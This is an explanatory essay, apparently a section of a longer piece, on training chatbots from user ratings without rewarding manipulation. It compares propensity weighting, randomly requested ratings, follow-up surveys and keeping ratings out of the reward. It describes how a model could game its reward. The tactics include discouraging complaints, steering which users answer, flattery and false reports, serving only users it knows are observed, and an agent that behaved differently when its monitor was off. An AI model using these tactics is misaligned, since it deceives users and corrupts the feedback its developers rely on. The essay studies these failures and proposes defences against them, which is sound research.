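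The second test used the simulated news service in which Krueger and colleagues had tried context swapping. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate, and their method slowed the change in those interests with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. It had little effect on which users stayed active, because the researchers did not treat loyalty as delicate. They had decided that a recommender may legitimately build loyalty through good service. A chatbot company worried about unhappy users leaving would have to treat whether users stay as delicate.

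Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat in that simulation, so the method is safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A chatbot that became friendlier for good reasons could still discourage complaints, and the company would lose the evidence in them.

The baseline also preserves any existing inequality between users. Suppose the model can satisfy either 50 otherwise dissatisfied users who rate 6% of the time or 100 who rate 2% of the time, and that these rates don't depend on whether the users are satisfied. The first option adds 6 to baseline net thumbs and the second adds 4. The model would satisfy the smaller group, even though it hasn't changed anyone's willingness to rate.

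### Measuring each version again

A company can get the missing propensities by drawing a new follow-up sample for every version. In the example with fewer complaints, the sample would show that about 300 in 1,000 users are still dissatisfied. Nine of them complained, so the new propensity is 3%. Dividing the nine complaints by 0.03 gives 300 dissatisfied users again, and estimated satisfaction returns to 70%.

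But the volunteered ratings contribute nothing to that result, because when the company divides nine complaints by 9/300, the nines cancel and leave 300. If it has a good follow-up sample, it already knows overall satisfaction without the ratings. It might still want them because they are more plentiful and could show which kinds of response work best.

For that use, one pair of propensities per version isn't enough. In the earlier example, a plain style satisfies 80% of users, and 1% of those satisfied users give a thumbs-up. A warm style satisfies 60%, and 3% of those give one. If the model uses each style in 500 conversations, 700 users are satisfied and 13 of them give a thumbs-up, so their average propensity is about 1.9%. Weighting by that average gives the correct overall satisfaction rate of 70%, but wrongly estimates 43% for the plain style and 97% for the warm style.

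Training on those scores would move the model towards the warm style, and satisfaction would fall. The company would have to know in advance every difference in style that the model could exploit, and would need a separate propensity for each.

The number of answers needed also rises with the pace of training. A margin of error of three points requires about 1,000 answers. A company that released a version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would need nearly 5,000 answers a day just to keep its overall figures current. It could update less often or limit how far the model changes between samples, but both would slow learning.

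### Letting the interface choose whom to ask

A simpler method is to use the follow-up answers as the reward, not volunteered ratings. The interface would choose users at random and ask each of them the same question. If all of them answered, the expected reward would be q, the share of satisfied users. The model could then raise it only by changing what users thought, which it could still do through flattery or false reports.

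The model must have no influence over who is asked to rate. If the interface picks from all conversations, a model can give a talkative, happy user more chances to be chosen by encouraging her to start new ones. The interface can avoid this by picking users first and then one conversation from each. If the rating question appears when a conversation ends, the model can affect the timing by saying goodbye early. The company could instead send the question at a fixed time, such as the next morning.

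The model also shouldn't know which users the interface has chosen. Otherwise it could learn to serve them well and neglect the rest, whose conversations never affect its reward. The agent that moved at random when its monitor was off is an extreme example of what can happen when a model learns only under observation.

Detecting a small difference between versions through random requests takes many conversations. For a difference between 70% and 80% satisfaction to be twice its standard error, a company needs about 150 answers for each version. For a difference between 70% and 71%, it needs about 16,600. If it asked in 1% of conversations and half the users answered, that would take 3.3 million conversations with each version. The company could use the answers to train a reward model, which would then score many more responses, but that model would have far less training data than one trained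 on a million labelled messages.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a related proposal by Uesato and colleagues (2020), decoupled approval, in which the agent gets feedback on a different action from the one it took. A chatbot could continue the conversation with one response and ask the user to rate another. Training would then not reinforce the first response for any effect it had on her willingness to rate. But she would have to read the second response to rate it, and reading it could also make her more or less likely to do so.

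### When half the sample stays silent

The guarantee depends on everyone answering, and many users won't. Suppose the interface prompts 100 users for a rating. Of these, 70 are satisfied and 50 answer. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally willing to answer, 35 of the answers are positive and the company correctly estimates 70%.

Now suppose the model can affect which half answers. If only satisfied users reply, the estimate is 100%. If all 30 dissatisfied users reply along with 20 satisfied ones, it is 40%. The model can add up to 30 points without satisfying any more users, as much as it could gain by satisfying everyone. A model that satisfied only half its users could also score 100% if they were the half that answered.

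Complete control over who answers is unlikely, but small shifts are valuable too. If five dissatisfied users who would have answered stay silent, and five more satisfied users answer in their place, 40 of the 50 answers are positive and the estimate rises to 80%, as it would if the model had satisfied ten more people. An apology at the end of a bad conversation, or a remark about how much surveys help, might have some of this effect.

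Counting everyone who doesn't answer as dissatisfied brings back the worst case's incentive to influence who answers. The score starts at 35%. Persuading every satisfied user to answer would double it to 70%, while satisfying all 100 users without changing the response rate would raise it only to 50%. However, there is much less opportunity to raise the score by influencing who answers than there is with thumbs ratings.

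A higher response rate limits the incentive more than a larger sample does. If 90 of the 100 users answered, the estimate could range only from 67% to 78%, so the model could gain at most eight points by changing who replied. Asking 10,000 people and hearing from 5,000 would still let the model gain the full 30 points.

Paying a small random sample of the users who didn't answer to do so, as in the earlier follow-up survey, can close most of the remaining gap. After the five swaps, the half who didn't answer includes 30 satisfied users and 20 dissatisfied ones, so a second round would bring the estimate back to about 70%. The model gains nothing from the swaps, because anyone it discourages from answering may be sampled in the second round.

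If one in ten people also refused in the second round, they would represent about 5% of the original sample. By controlling who refused, the model could raise the estimate to at most 74%. Some incentive would remain, but it would be hard to exploit because the model would have to influence how people respond to an offer of money made after the conversation ended.

### Keeping ratings out of the reward

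A company can also stop using voluntary ratings to reward the model and read them to find faults instead. Twenty thumbs-down on conversations about spreadsheets may reveal a broken formula even if they don't reliably measure overall satisfaction. Developers can reproduce the fault, add it to their tests and train the model to pass them. The reward then depends on whether the formula works, so the model wouldn't earn more by silencing complaints.

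Replacing user ratings as a reward requires another source that is good enough to train on. Tests can provide one for fixing broken formulas, but not for companionship or advice. Paid annotators can judge those, and they must rate every response they receive, but their standards may differ from those of users. Without user ratings as a reward, the company also loses cheap information about what users want.

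The incentive can return when the company chooses which version to release. If it keeps whichever version gets fewer complaints, it selects for users staying silent as well as for quality, though training involves far more such choices. The company could base release decisions on a random follow-up sample and use the volunteered ratings only to find faults. Finding faults this way is still biased, because developers will tend to fix the problems of people who complain.

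Of these remedies, only leaving ratings out of the reward has had a controlled test on a language model in a live product. In Meta's heart study, the version with no weight on hearts said goodbye least often, but the study didn't measure satisfaction separately, so we don't know whether that version's users were better off. Meta's other team used predicted thumbs-up only to help choose among finished responses, but didn't test how much that restriction reduced the incentive.

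The evidence for the other remedies comes from theory and much simpler systems. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on the ice-cream problem and the simulated news service. Research on monitored decision processes uses small grids, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave real applications and untruthful rewards to future work. Schnabel and colleagues used assigned ratings to estimate propensities for songs, but their data set was fixed, so no model could react to the weights. Random sampling has a much longer history in surveys, where the people asking usually aren't training a system on the answers. No published experiment seems to compare language models trained on randomly requested ratings with those trained on volunteered ratings.
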